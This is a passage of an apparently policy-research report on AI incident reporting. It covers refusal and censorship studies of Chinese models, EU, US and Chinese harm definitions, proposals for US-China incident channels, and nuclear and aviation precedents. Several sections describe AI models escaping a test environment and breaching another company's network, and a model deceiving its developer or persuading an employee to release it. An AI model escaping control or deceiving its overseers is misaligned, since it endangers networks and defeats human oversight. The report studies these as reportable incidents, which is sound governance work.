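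The differences are much smaller across political and social topics as a whole. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese, which is less than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (3.9%) but more than GPT-5 (1.2%). Its refusals were most common on topics that are sensitive in China. Chinese models seem to restrict a fairly narrow set of subjects and otherwise behave much like American ones.

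### Deliberate training or censored sources?

These results do not prove that developers trained their models to avoid politics. Models learn from text, and Chinese censors have removed a lot of political text from the internet over the past two decades. A model could pick up the government's preferences from the remaining text, even if its developer did nothing to encourage them.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *State media control influences large language models* (2026), by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 1.6% of the documents matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

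They then gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on scripted Chinese news. After only 6,400 articles, when asked in Chinese about China's government, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. In a blind comparison by nine human raters, Waight and colleagues found that a model's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer 75% of the time. The commercial models they studied include ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers do not have to follow China's content rules, so a favourable tone is weak evidence of deliberate training.

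Refusals are harder to explain this way. Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese source text were the whole explanation, a model should refuse far more in Chinese. Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions and found that the two groups of models differed much less on them. General differences in quality or in what customers want would probably have affected those questions too.

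The second check works well against those explanations but less well against censored source text, because censors target sensitive material, so gaps in the training data should also matter most on sensitive questions. Pan and Xu's measure of refusal also includes phrases such as "I do not know", which might be true if the model had never seen the information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which tested questions about political figures, found that some apparent refusals were of this kind.

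ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and the three later Chinese models refused at least three times as often. The Measures might explain the difference, but so might ChatGLM's academic origins. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues changed only the place names in their requests, so a model's general caution cannot explain why it refused one version and answered another. They also asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three did so, and they correctly labelled political criticism as not involving mobilisation 95% of the time. Yet the Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Evidently, they did not refuse simply because they mistook criticism for mobilisation.

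However, the American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China, and almost none of the others. Chinese regulation does not apply to their developers, so something else must affect how models treat political activity in China. It could be the source text, or the risk to a user who might be there. The same factor could also explain part of the larger gap in the Chinese models.

The effect of the setting also shrank in Chinese, from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This is partly because the models more often avoided the question without openly refusing, for example by sending users to official channels. They did this in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. Counting these answers as refusals makes the effect larger, but still smaller than 62 points. An evaluator who counted only open refusals would underestimate how often Chinese users fail to get help.

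The restrictions could be in the model itself or only in the company's online service. *R1dacted* (2025) investigates censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that people run on their own computers, where DeepSeek's servers cannot block an answer. Any restrictions that remain in those copies must come from the model, though they could result from either its original training text or its later training.

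Removing refusals does not make a model neutral either. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) reports that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still gave answers that followed official Chinese positions. The study tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found official guidance in all of them. Chinese source text alone would not easily explain why some Qwen models gave guided answers in English that they did not give in Chinese. The study relies on close reading rather than counts, and its funding came from a Swedish state agency that counters foreign influence.

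*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation rules together, so their effects are hard to separate from outside. China's standard makes this harder. When a developer discards a news site because more than 5% of its content is unlawful, the resulting gap in the model's knowledge is both a data problem and a deliberate choice.

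The most plausible explanation is that source text accounts for much of the favourable tone, while deliberate training and filtering account for most of the refusals. The second claim rests partly on the rules. The Chinese government tells companies to train models to refuse certain questions, audits them on it, and announces that they have complied, so it would be surprising if this had no effect.

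### Has EU or US law changed any models?

None of these studies tests whether EU rights law or US catastrophe law has changed how models behave. It is mostly too early to test this in Europe, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. No company has therefore had to report a discriminatory hiring tool under Article 73 yet. Some developers may already be testing for bias because they expect the rules, but equality law and customers' complaints also give them reason to.

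Any effect of EU law would also be hard to isolate. Researchers can compare Chinese models with American ones because Chinese developers face content rules that American developers do not. But the big American companies sell much the same models in Europe as elsewhere, so if EU law made a model fairer, it would probably be fairer in the US too. A better test would compare versions of the same hiring software from before and after December 2027, using applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex.

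SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and fines them if they fail to report an incident. It does not include test questions or a required refusal rate. Leading American developers were already training their models to refuse help with biological weapons before the law passed, so refusals today are weak evidence of the law's effect.

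American companies also train their models to avoid many things that no incident law mentions, such as slurs and sexual content involving real people. In the United States, then, the company usually chooses most of what its model is aligned to. An incident list can only show what a government wants from AI, which may differ a lot from what its citizens get if the government leaves most of these choices to developers.

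### The order on "woke AI"

The US incident laws do not cover political opinions, but American governments are not indifferent to them. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

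The order's examples of unwanted AI behavior include an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the Founding Fathers. Its second condition bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

Contracts must include both conditions. If a supplier breaks them and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. This gives a company that wants federal customers a financial reason to test and retrain its models, much as a fine would. Purchasing contracts can therefore affect how models behave, and someone who looked only at incident laws would miss this.

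Supporters can say that the order demands neutrality, the opposite of China's demand for core socialist values. The order also doesn't cover sales to private customers, and a supplier can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions and test results. These differences are important. An American company can sell different versions to different customers, but a Chinese company cannot offer the public a critical model even if it sells the government an obedient one.

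But the order names DEI as a dogma and names no conservative equivalent, so it isn't neutral about which ideas count as dogma. To be safe, a developer could make its model avoid racial inequality altogether, just as a Chinese developer might block anything doubtful. Researchers could check whether companies have done this with the kind of testing that Liu and colleagues carried out, using matched requests about left-wing and right-wing causes.

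CAISI's evaluations are another sign that political content matters to the US government. The administration, which objects to state AI laws, has this federal laboratory count how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The administration treats those answers as a possible national security risk, but no US incident law would require anyone to report them.

The order also shows why it matters which government issued a text. California's legislature wrote SB 53 and a Republican president signed the order, and they disagree about much else. Combining the two into "the American position" would produce a set of values that few Americans hold. The EU has a milder version of this problem, because national governments, the European Parliament and the Commission each wanted different things from the AI Act.

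### Other reasons a harm is on a list

Even when a list comes from a single government, values are only one influence on it, and the agency in charge may matter as much. Sheehan and Singer note that the two bodies that published China's AI Safety Governance Framework both come under the Cyberspace Administration. That agency mainly deals with the internet, so it is unsurprising that its lists include online content. China's industry ministry gave more space to individuals' rights in its plan, and a list of disasters suits California's emergency office.

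An agency may also leave out a harm because it could not check the reports. This helps explain what SB 53 omits, but not why other lists include harms that are hard to verify. The EU included rights breaches, which are among the hardest, and China has used thousands of questions and keywords to make political content measurable. A government that takes this much trouble to cover a harm probably cares about it.

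Lobbying also affects the lists, as it did with SB 53. In China, companies also take part in drafting, though less publicly. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025 include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and iFlytek, whose tablet was at the centre of the Mao essay scandal. They worked with universities, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry.

The companies may have influenced the numbers. A pass rate of 90% allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, which is lenient for a government that supposedly tolerates no dissent. The limit on unnecessary refusals suits companies that want to sell useful products, but it also suits a government that wants its AI industry to grow, so it is hard to say who asked for it.

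Finally, the drafters borrowed from earlier rules. The EU took its deadlines from medical-device law, China reused categories from 2007, and New York and Illinois adopted California's wording. Copied text is weak evidence of what the later drafters thought, because they may have just wanted to avoid writing a new definition. Their changes are better evidence. The medical-device rules have no category for fundamental rights, so the EU's drafters chose to add one. Similarly, China's drafters chose to put "reactionary propaganda" in the 2023 revision.

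If a government adds to its list a harm that its template lacked, takes on the work of checking for it and punishes companies that cause it, the harm very probably matters to that government. Political content in China clearly meets all three conditions. Fundamental rights in the EU meet the first two, and will meet the third if the authorities enforce the rules. An omission is much weaker evidence, because the same government may deal with the harm through a contract, a court or another agency.

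Occasionally an omission does reflect a government's values. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended deleting references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, so their absence would be deliberate.

### What the public thinks

A government's list may also differ from what its people want. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares, although their national government has passed no general AI law.

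Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. In that survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, China has the most detailed rules on chatbot answers and seems to have one of the most optimistic publics. This may be because people there trust the rules, or the rules may have little to do with their opinions.

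A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries is better evidence of which harms people would list than general optimism about AI. It found that 87% of respondents wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation. China lists this harm and the US state incident laws leave it out, so on this point China's list may be closer than California's to public opinion in many democracies. But the Chinese categories cover criticism as well as falsehoods, and support for a law against falsehoods does not imply support for a law against criticism.

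Polling Chinese citizens would not settle whether they agree with the political entries. Liu and colleagues draw on research into "preference falsification", in which people living under repression hide their real opinions. Someone who dislikes the ban on "reactionary" content has good reason not to tell a pollster, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject makes it harder to find out how many others share that view.

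## Proposals for sharing reports between countries that disagree about harm

Two governments can disagree about political speech and still want to warn each other that an AI system has escaped from a test or attacked a hospital. To do so, they need a way to decide which events deserve a warning. They could share only incidents that fall within a *common core* of harm categories both recognise. They could fill in the same form but describe the harm in their own terms. Or they could keep their own records and translate between them with a conversion table, called a *crosswalk*.

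Sharing between countries differs from the company reporting that laws such as SB 53 require. Wei and Heim describe reporting as one-way and hierarchical, while sharing runs in several directions between parties with no authority over one another. China cannot fine the United States for failing to disclose an incident, so a scheme will last only if each government benefits from it.

### A channel without a definition

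On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

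Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an incident channel. The official American text refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident.

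The practical arrangements also seemed unsettled. On 3 October, Bessent was still proposing a notification process, on the assumption that Beijing would agree (The News International, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

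The US and Chinese governments could both accept Bessent's phrase about national security as a definition and still mean quite different events. In Chinese doctrine, political security is the foundation of national security, so a widely shared essay attacking the Communist Party could qualify as an incident.

The United States has also limited the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States would therefore probably join a reporting scheme now only if it were narrow and required no changes to domestic law.

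Even a narrow scheme needs a source of information, and no general federal law requires American AI companies to report incidents to the federal government. The government could pass on what companies volunteer or what California forwards, but it may learn of an escape from the news.

### A common core

The obvious candidates for a shared list of reportable incidents are AI help with weapons that could kill many people, major cyberattacks, and loss of control over an AI system. Harm from all three can cross borders quickly. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese leaders might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt notice from the US would give them another explanation before they decided how to respond. The best argument for this design is that neither side would have to accept the other's views on speech or discrimination to benefit from that notice.

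*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides some evidence that such a core exists. It compares Chinese documents with the EU's Code of Practice and with the laws of California and New York, and finds "emerging global convergence" on frontier safety policies. A developer with such a policy decides in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, and what precautions to take if a model has them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the EU Code and SB 53 all mention weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

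The governments also have similar ideas of what a catastrophe is. Zhang and colleagues expect a catastrophe to involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They consider this consistent with SB 53 and with the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan.

This convergence is weaker on the Chinese side. California and New York require frontier safety policies by law, and the EU includes them in its Code. In China, Zhang and colleagues are only proposing that regulators require them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework in July 2025, with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can trigger limits on developing or releasing a model. Seventeen leading Chinese companies had signed more general safety commitments in December 2024.

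Companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises. Three Chinese companies pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues found that none had done so. Eight of the twenty signatories worldwide had not published one, including some from outside China.

Agreement about risks extends only partly to incident definitions. The table shows when each danger becomes a reportable incident.

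| Danger | China | EU, general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | No incident category, but Article 14 applies if the answer is unlawful | After a death or another listed harm | After harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Major cyberattack | If it ranks in one of the top three grades | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, under the voluntary Code | After an injury or a catastrophic loss, if the law's other conditions apply |
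| Loss of control | No separate category | After a listed harm | After a death or injury |

The three governments want developers to prepare for much the same disasters, but they would ask for reports at different points. A common core of reportable incidents would need its own definition, because no existing definition would suit all three.

Its threshold would matter as much as its categories. If the governments shared only catastrophes, the channel would have stayed silent about the Hugging Face breach. It would be more useful if it also covered AI hazards, such as an escape that has not yet hurt anyone. An American notice about that breach might have read:

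- **Type of event:** loss of control; cyberattack.
- **What happened:** AI models left a test environment and broke into another company's network.
- **Known effects:** access to some internal datasets, service credentials and four accounts on other services; no known injuries.
- **Status:** investigation continuing.
- **Request:** check for related activity on networks in your country.

The notice leaves out the name of the model, the software flaw it used and the instructions it received. A Chinese network operator could start looking for unusual traffic without these details, although technical signs of the intrusion would make the search easier.

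### One form, several labels

Governments could share reports of a much wider range of events if they agreed on a form without first agreeing on what counts as harm. The OECD has designed most of one. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible items from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incident monitor, AI system classification and product recall portal. They kept the ten items that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill important gaps.

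Only seven of the resulting 29 items are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it;
- information about the person or body submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, from "hazard" to "disaster";
- the type of harm.

In Perset and colleagues' framework, the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are optional. This suits a member of the public who knows only some of the details. It would be a serious weakness between governments, because a valid report could omit where the event happened and which model was involved. Adopters can make more items mandatory, and governments would probably have to.

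Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reports in a common form before they build separate systems, because aligning them afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". The OECD also says a standard framework would help governments cooperate on AI risks before those risks escalate. The framework would leave each country free to decide how to respond to an incident.

A form can also show researchers exactly where two governments' descriptions of the same event differ, and Perset and colleagues expect policymakers to learn from such comparisons. A common core would hide these differences because it would exclude the disputed events.

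However, the harm categories on the OECD's form fit some countries' definitions better than others. The options are physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, "public interest/critical infrastructure", human or fundamental rights, and "other", with no separate option for political content. A Chinese official could file the Mao essay under "public interest/critical infrastructure", because China's 2007 guidelines defined content incidents partly by their effect on the public interest. A French official who saw only that label might assume the report was about an infrastructure failure, such as a power cut.

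An extra field for each government's own legal category would reduce this confusion. The sample form below covers the antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok. The last three rows are additions to the OECD's design.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Chatbot publishes antisemitic posts on a social network |
| Description | On 8 July 2025, after a software update, Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims |
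| Link to the AI system | Direct cause |
| Submitter | A national regulator |
| Supporting material | Copies of the posts; xAI's explanation |
| Severity | Incident |
| Harm type | Human or fundamental rights |
| Chinese label | Unlawful content, Interim Measures, Articles 4 and 14 |
| EU label | Undecided: possible breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| California label | None |

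A reader in any of these places could learn that a software update had changed a chatbot's behaviour within hours, and could check similar products, even though the Californian label was empty.

The severity item would cause more trouble. Submitters can choose more than one severity rating, but the form has no separate entry for each government. A government that considers an event harmless also cannot sensibly call it a hazard or a disaster. The form would need to give each government its own entry or replace the rating with facts, such as the number of people affected. The OECD's form already includes such figures as an optional item.

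It is also unclear whether China, which does not appear among the contributors, would use an OECD form. The form may therefore work best at first between the countries that need it least, because they already share most of the OECD's categories.

### A crosswalk between categories

A crosswalk is a table showing which foreign category, if any, corresponds to each of a government's own categories. Each government keeps its own records and needs no new form. The main attraction is that governments could apply the table to reports they already hold without changing any law.

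The table below is a simplified example. "Code" refers to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

| Harm | Chinese rules | OECD form | EU rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of an AI service | Network attack | Property or infrastructure, depending on the damage | Cybersecurity breach (Code) | Altering or stealing model weights, if someone is hurt |
| Long power cut | Harm to critical information infrastructure | Public interest/critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Only as part of a catastrophe |
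| Death or injury | Mostly under other laws | Physical | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury with a listed cause |
| Discrimination | A risk in model testing | Human or fundamental rights | Breach of fundamental rights obligations | None |
| Online fraud | Information content security | Economic or property | Possibly serious harm to property | Only as part of a catastrophe |
| Model deceives its developer | No clear category | Hazard, if it could plausibly cause harm | None until a listed harm occurs | Deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
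| "Reactionary propaganda" | Information content security | Other | None | None |

The categories for hacking and infrastructure failures match fairly well across jurisdictions. The EU, the OECD and China's testing rules also cover discrimination, but California's SB 53 does not. California's category for deceptive models has no equivalent in the Chinese incident standards, and China's category for political content has none in California.

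The fraud row shows why a crosswalk has to map sub-types. If the table linked all of China's "information content security" to "economic harm" or "disinformation", a report about a critical essay would reach other countries under a familiar but wrong label.

Categories with the same name can also have different thresholds. For property damage, the threshold is far lower in the EU than in California. A good crosswalk would therefore list the threshold next to each category. Otherwise, someone might conclude that Europe had thousands of property incidents and California had none, even though the same things had happened in both.

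Suppose that a hacker alters a large Chinese chatbot so that it leaks users' data and repeats anti-government slogans. A crosswalk would divide the Chinese report into separate entries:

- **Network attack:** matches a cybersecurity breach under the EU Code; no Californian match unless someone is hurt.
- **Data leak:** matches the OECD's rights category and may fall under EU privacy law; no Californian match.
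- **Reactionary propaganda:** no counterpart; keep the Chinese label and do not convert it.

European officials would learn about the attack and the leak without having to treat the slogans as a harm. Keeping the original label would also show them what the translation left out.

A crosswalk's weak point is that it relies on people within each country applying their own categories consistently. The MIT tracker's two reviewers showed only fair agreement on severity, and translation would add further errors. A crosswalk therefore seems better suited to comparing years of records than to an emergency, when an official needs a description of the event more than a category.

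### Safety, rights and security

Wei and Heim suggest another way to divide incidents, based on who or what needs protection. In a *safety incident*, an AI system harms or could harm people, property or the environment. In a *rights incident*, it violates or could violate someone's legal, civil or human rights. In a *security incident*, an outsider exploits a weakness in the system.

Safety and security incidents need different treatment because sharing the details of a safety problem helps other developers avoid it, while sharing the details of a security weakness can help attackers. A company can often fix a software flaw with a patch, but an AI model's failures are probabilistic, and the same fault may reappear in slightly different conversations. Most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim reviewed in other industries do not accept both safety and rights incidents, perhaps because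 in the past people, rather than machines, caused most rights violations.

This suggests sharing reports internationally through separate channels with different members. The United States and China could exchange safety notices without first agreeing about discrimination. The EU could share reports about rights with countries whose equality and privacy laws resemble its own. Governments would probably share details of security weaknesses only with those they trust.

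The political content that China counts as an incident does not fit into any of these channels. An essay critical of Mao injures nobody, and it need not violate anyone's rights or involve an attack on the system that wrote it. China could reasonably argue that the classification leaves out harm to society, since the OECD's definition includes harm to "communities". But the classification shows how much of China's list other countries could accept without that category.

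Incidents often fall under more than one type. Wei and Heim give the example of a discriminatory output that leads to physical injury. The Hugging Face breach was a safety incident for OpenAI, whose models caused harm outside the company, and a security incident for Hugging Face, whose network the models entered. If safety and security incidents were reported through entirely separate channels, each channel could receive only part of the information about an event like this.

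Wei and Heim therefore also consider a single system that accepts every type of report and sends it to the right place. This would work well within one country. A US agency could receive the full account of the breach, send the safety part to China and keep the security details within the US. Persuading rival governments to trust a single international office with everything would be much harder.

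### What happens to rights

A common core would leave out most of the incidents the EU created its rights category to reveal. If governments put their money and staff into a channel for catastrophes, they might start to treat a discriminatory hiring system as a minor domestic matter. Public databases record far more false arrests, scams and sexual deepfakes than mass-casualty attacks, so the core would also miss most of the harm people report now.

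One answer is to let countries share other reports outside the core. The EU can share rights reports with willing partners while the United States and China share notices about escaped models. The governments could also state in the agreement that the core does not limit what anyone reports at home. That would protect the legal position of rights reporting but would not guarantee funding for it.

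The core could also cover some rights. Chinese, EU and US law all ban at least some discrimination by ethnicity and sex, so they could exchange reports on biased hiring software without agreeing about political speech. Sharing reports about freedom of expression would be much harder, because the EU may treat the removal of lawful criticism as the harm, while China treats the criticism itself that way.

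### Users' names and companies' secrets

Shared reports about content could expose the people who produced it. For example, a Chinese student in Paris might ask a chatbot to help write a petition against the Communist Party. If the company's report quoted the student and reached Beijing, the police might be able to identify the student or question relatives in China. This danger is realistic because Chinese providers must already report illegal use of their services to the authorities.

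Personal information could easily enter a shared record. The OECD's form, for example, requires the submitter's email address and includes a free-text description that could contain anything. Governments could remove names, addresses and the exact words of a conversation before sharing a report. Wei and Heim describe two ways to protect a source: confidential systems, which reveal the source's name only to trusted parties, and anonymous systems, which reveal it to nobody.

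Removing names from a report may not protect the people in it, since a few unusual details can identify someone. A safer rule would be not to share reports about political content at all, and to share other reports only if the recipient also recognises the harm. This would block some useful reports, such as one about a foreign influence campaign that used a chatbot. Governments could still share incident counts and a general description of how the campaign worked.

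Companies and intelligence agencies worry instead that reports would reveal weaknesses to rivals. The OECD's form has an optional item for the steps needed to reproduce an incident. These steps may be the most useful part of the report for an engineer trying to fix a similar model, but an attacker could also follow them.

The usual proposal is for countries to share an incident's consequences first and its method later or never. This works for an escaped model, because a country can search its networks without knowing how the escape began. It works less well for a flaw in widely used software, because other countries stay exposed until they know what to patch. The reporting country then has to weigh its rivals' safety against the chance that they will exploit the flaw before others fix it.

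Even a short notice from the United States that a model had found an unknown flaw and escaped would show China what American models can do. In the Hugging Face case, such a notice would have given away little, since both companies went public within days. In other cases, the governments would probably keep quiet. The United States would be unlikely to notify China about the theft of a model's weights if it suspected Chinese spies, so silence on the channel would not mean that nothing had happened.

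### Dissent under another name

A government could put political content into the common core by calling it a cyberattack or a loss of control. China's draft guide for grading cybersecurity incidents already links political content to cyberattacks by counting the spread of unlawful information after someone hacks an important website. If activists used an AI agent to put slogans on a government site, China could truthfully report an AI-assisted attack, and might ask other governments to help find the activists.

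"Loss of control" can be read even more broadly. If a Chinese chatbot answered a forbidden question despite its training, an official could say the developer had lost control of it. California's SB 53 does not define the phrase either.

A careful definition would prevent much of this. The governments could require a notice to state which computer system someone entered without permission, or what the AI system did against its developer's instructions, and they could exclude cases in which a model only produced text. This exclusion would keep the Mao essay out of the core, but it would also keep out a model that used text to persuade an employee to release it. An exception for deceiving or manipulating people to escape control would bring that case back in.

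The activists' attack would still qualify, because someone broke into a website. The better protection in that case is to limit what the sender can demand in a notice. A recipient could agree to check its own networks without promising to investigate, arrest or name anyone. It could also decline to record the slogans as a harm, as in the crosswalk example.

China might reasonably ask for the same protection. American officials could describe a Chinese model's repetition of Party positions as a national security incident, since the US government already tests Chinese models for this. A rule that excludes the content of political speech from the reporting channel would bind both sides, so it would be easier to defend than a rule aimed at Chinese censorship.

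### The Paris Call, the UN and Chinese proposals

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. Published accounts do not give a shared definition of a serious incident. France could use the definition in the EU's AI Act, but that definition does not bind Canada.

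Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He left the definition of an incident to later negotiations. The UN's AI advisory body had already called for a global incident reporting system in 2023, according to Wei and Heim. A binding agreement is unlikely for now because the US government objects to global governance.

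China's July 2025 plan for international cooperation, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, supports "threat information sharing and emergency response mechanisms", though Wei and Heim say it is uncertain how China will put this into practice. In the same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither initiative appears to have produced a definition of an AI incident.

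The Chinese-sponsored work at the International Telecommunication Union is more likely to produce one, because it concerns incident guidelines for generative AI. China, the United States and every EU country are members of the union, so they can all comment on the draft. They could ask for separate entries for fraud, terrorism and political content instead of one entry for "information content security". Governments that reject the political entry could still use the others.

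## What reporting systems in other fields show

Governments that distrust one another already exchange reports about nuclear accidents, plane crashes and epidemics. The same governments have argued since the 1990s about whether agreements on computer security should cover harmful content as well as hacking. One possible explanation is that rivals can share reports about physical events whose effects may cross borders, but not about content. If so, the US-China channel is more likely to work for escaped models than for political content such as essays about Mao.

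### Nuclear accidents

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that day. It needed the consent of only three states and came into force a month later.

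The duty to notify applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must also promptly supply details such as the cause, the weather and the likely spread. Each state keeps a contact point available at all hours, and can mark information as confidential. Unlike most of the AI incident laws, the convention covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone, because a likely release is enough to trigger the duty.

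The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Its best-known failure was in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied being the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so Russia could also have argued that they fell below the convention's threshold for notification.

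A government that hides a nuclear accident will probably be found out, because radioactive material drifts abroad and its composition helps investigators trace its origin. AI incidents are easier to hide. Hugging Face could see that someone had entered its network, but an intrusion does not reliably show which model was responsible or which country it came from. Copies of an escaped model could also run in several countries at once, whereas a nuclear accident happens in one place.

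### A scale for severity

Nuclear regulators use a common severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency developed it in 1990 to communicate how serious an event is, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The manual bases ratings on harm to people and the environment, damage to radiation barriers, and failures of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent accidents. An event can therefore be rated because safeguards failed, even if nobody was exposed to radiation.

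The IAEA encourages its members to share information about events at INES Level 2 and above, and almost 80 of them have appointed national INES officers. In the United States, power companies report events under American rules and don't have to use INES. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works out the INES rating itself, which is a small working example of a crosswalk between two reporting systems.

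The scale is less useful in an emergency. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at Level 4 and took a month to raise it to Level 7. The duty to notify under the 1986 convention does not depend on an INES rating, so a slow rating does not delay notification. An AI scale would also have no measurement comparable to radiation dose, which may be one reason the MIT tracker's two reviewers agreed so little about severity.

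### Plane crashes

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, first published it in 1951, and the current edition is ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024).

Aviation's definition of an accident is almost entirely physical. According to *Accident*, a reference entry, an accident has occurred if someone dies or is seriously hurt by being in the aircraft, touching part of it or being exposed to its jet blast. Serious damage to the aircraft also counts, as does its disappearance. For an aircraft with people on board, the event must happen between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time the last one leaves.

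In aviation, a *serious incident* is one in which an accident nearly occurred. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, published by Malta's air accident investigators, notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". California's SB 53 mostly makes reporting depend on the result, since a loss of control is reportable only if someone is hurt.

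The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can take part. A country that lost many citizens may also send an expert, who can visit the scene, see the facts investigators release and receive the final report. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* says that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. This makes it easier for a government to share facts without admitting fault, although courts can still decide who was responsible.

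Rivals have cooperated under these rules. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators took part, and their laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the cockpit voice recorder. But the Chinese authorities treated the explanation for the crash as sensitive. They had published no final report by 2025, when the country's aviation regulator reportedly refused a request for information because disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

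Late reports are common in aviation too. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says that states completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their commitments. It suggests that many states have lost the capacity to investigate because accidents have become so rare. The accident rate fell from one in about 269,000 flights in 2005 to one in 760,000 in 2025. In its annual safety review, IATA (2026) found that Africa accounted for most of the accidents since 2018 that nobody could classify precisely, partly for lack of information. However, ICAO has reported that a growing share of accidents now have a published final report, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports*.

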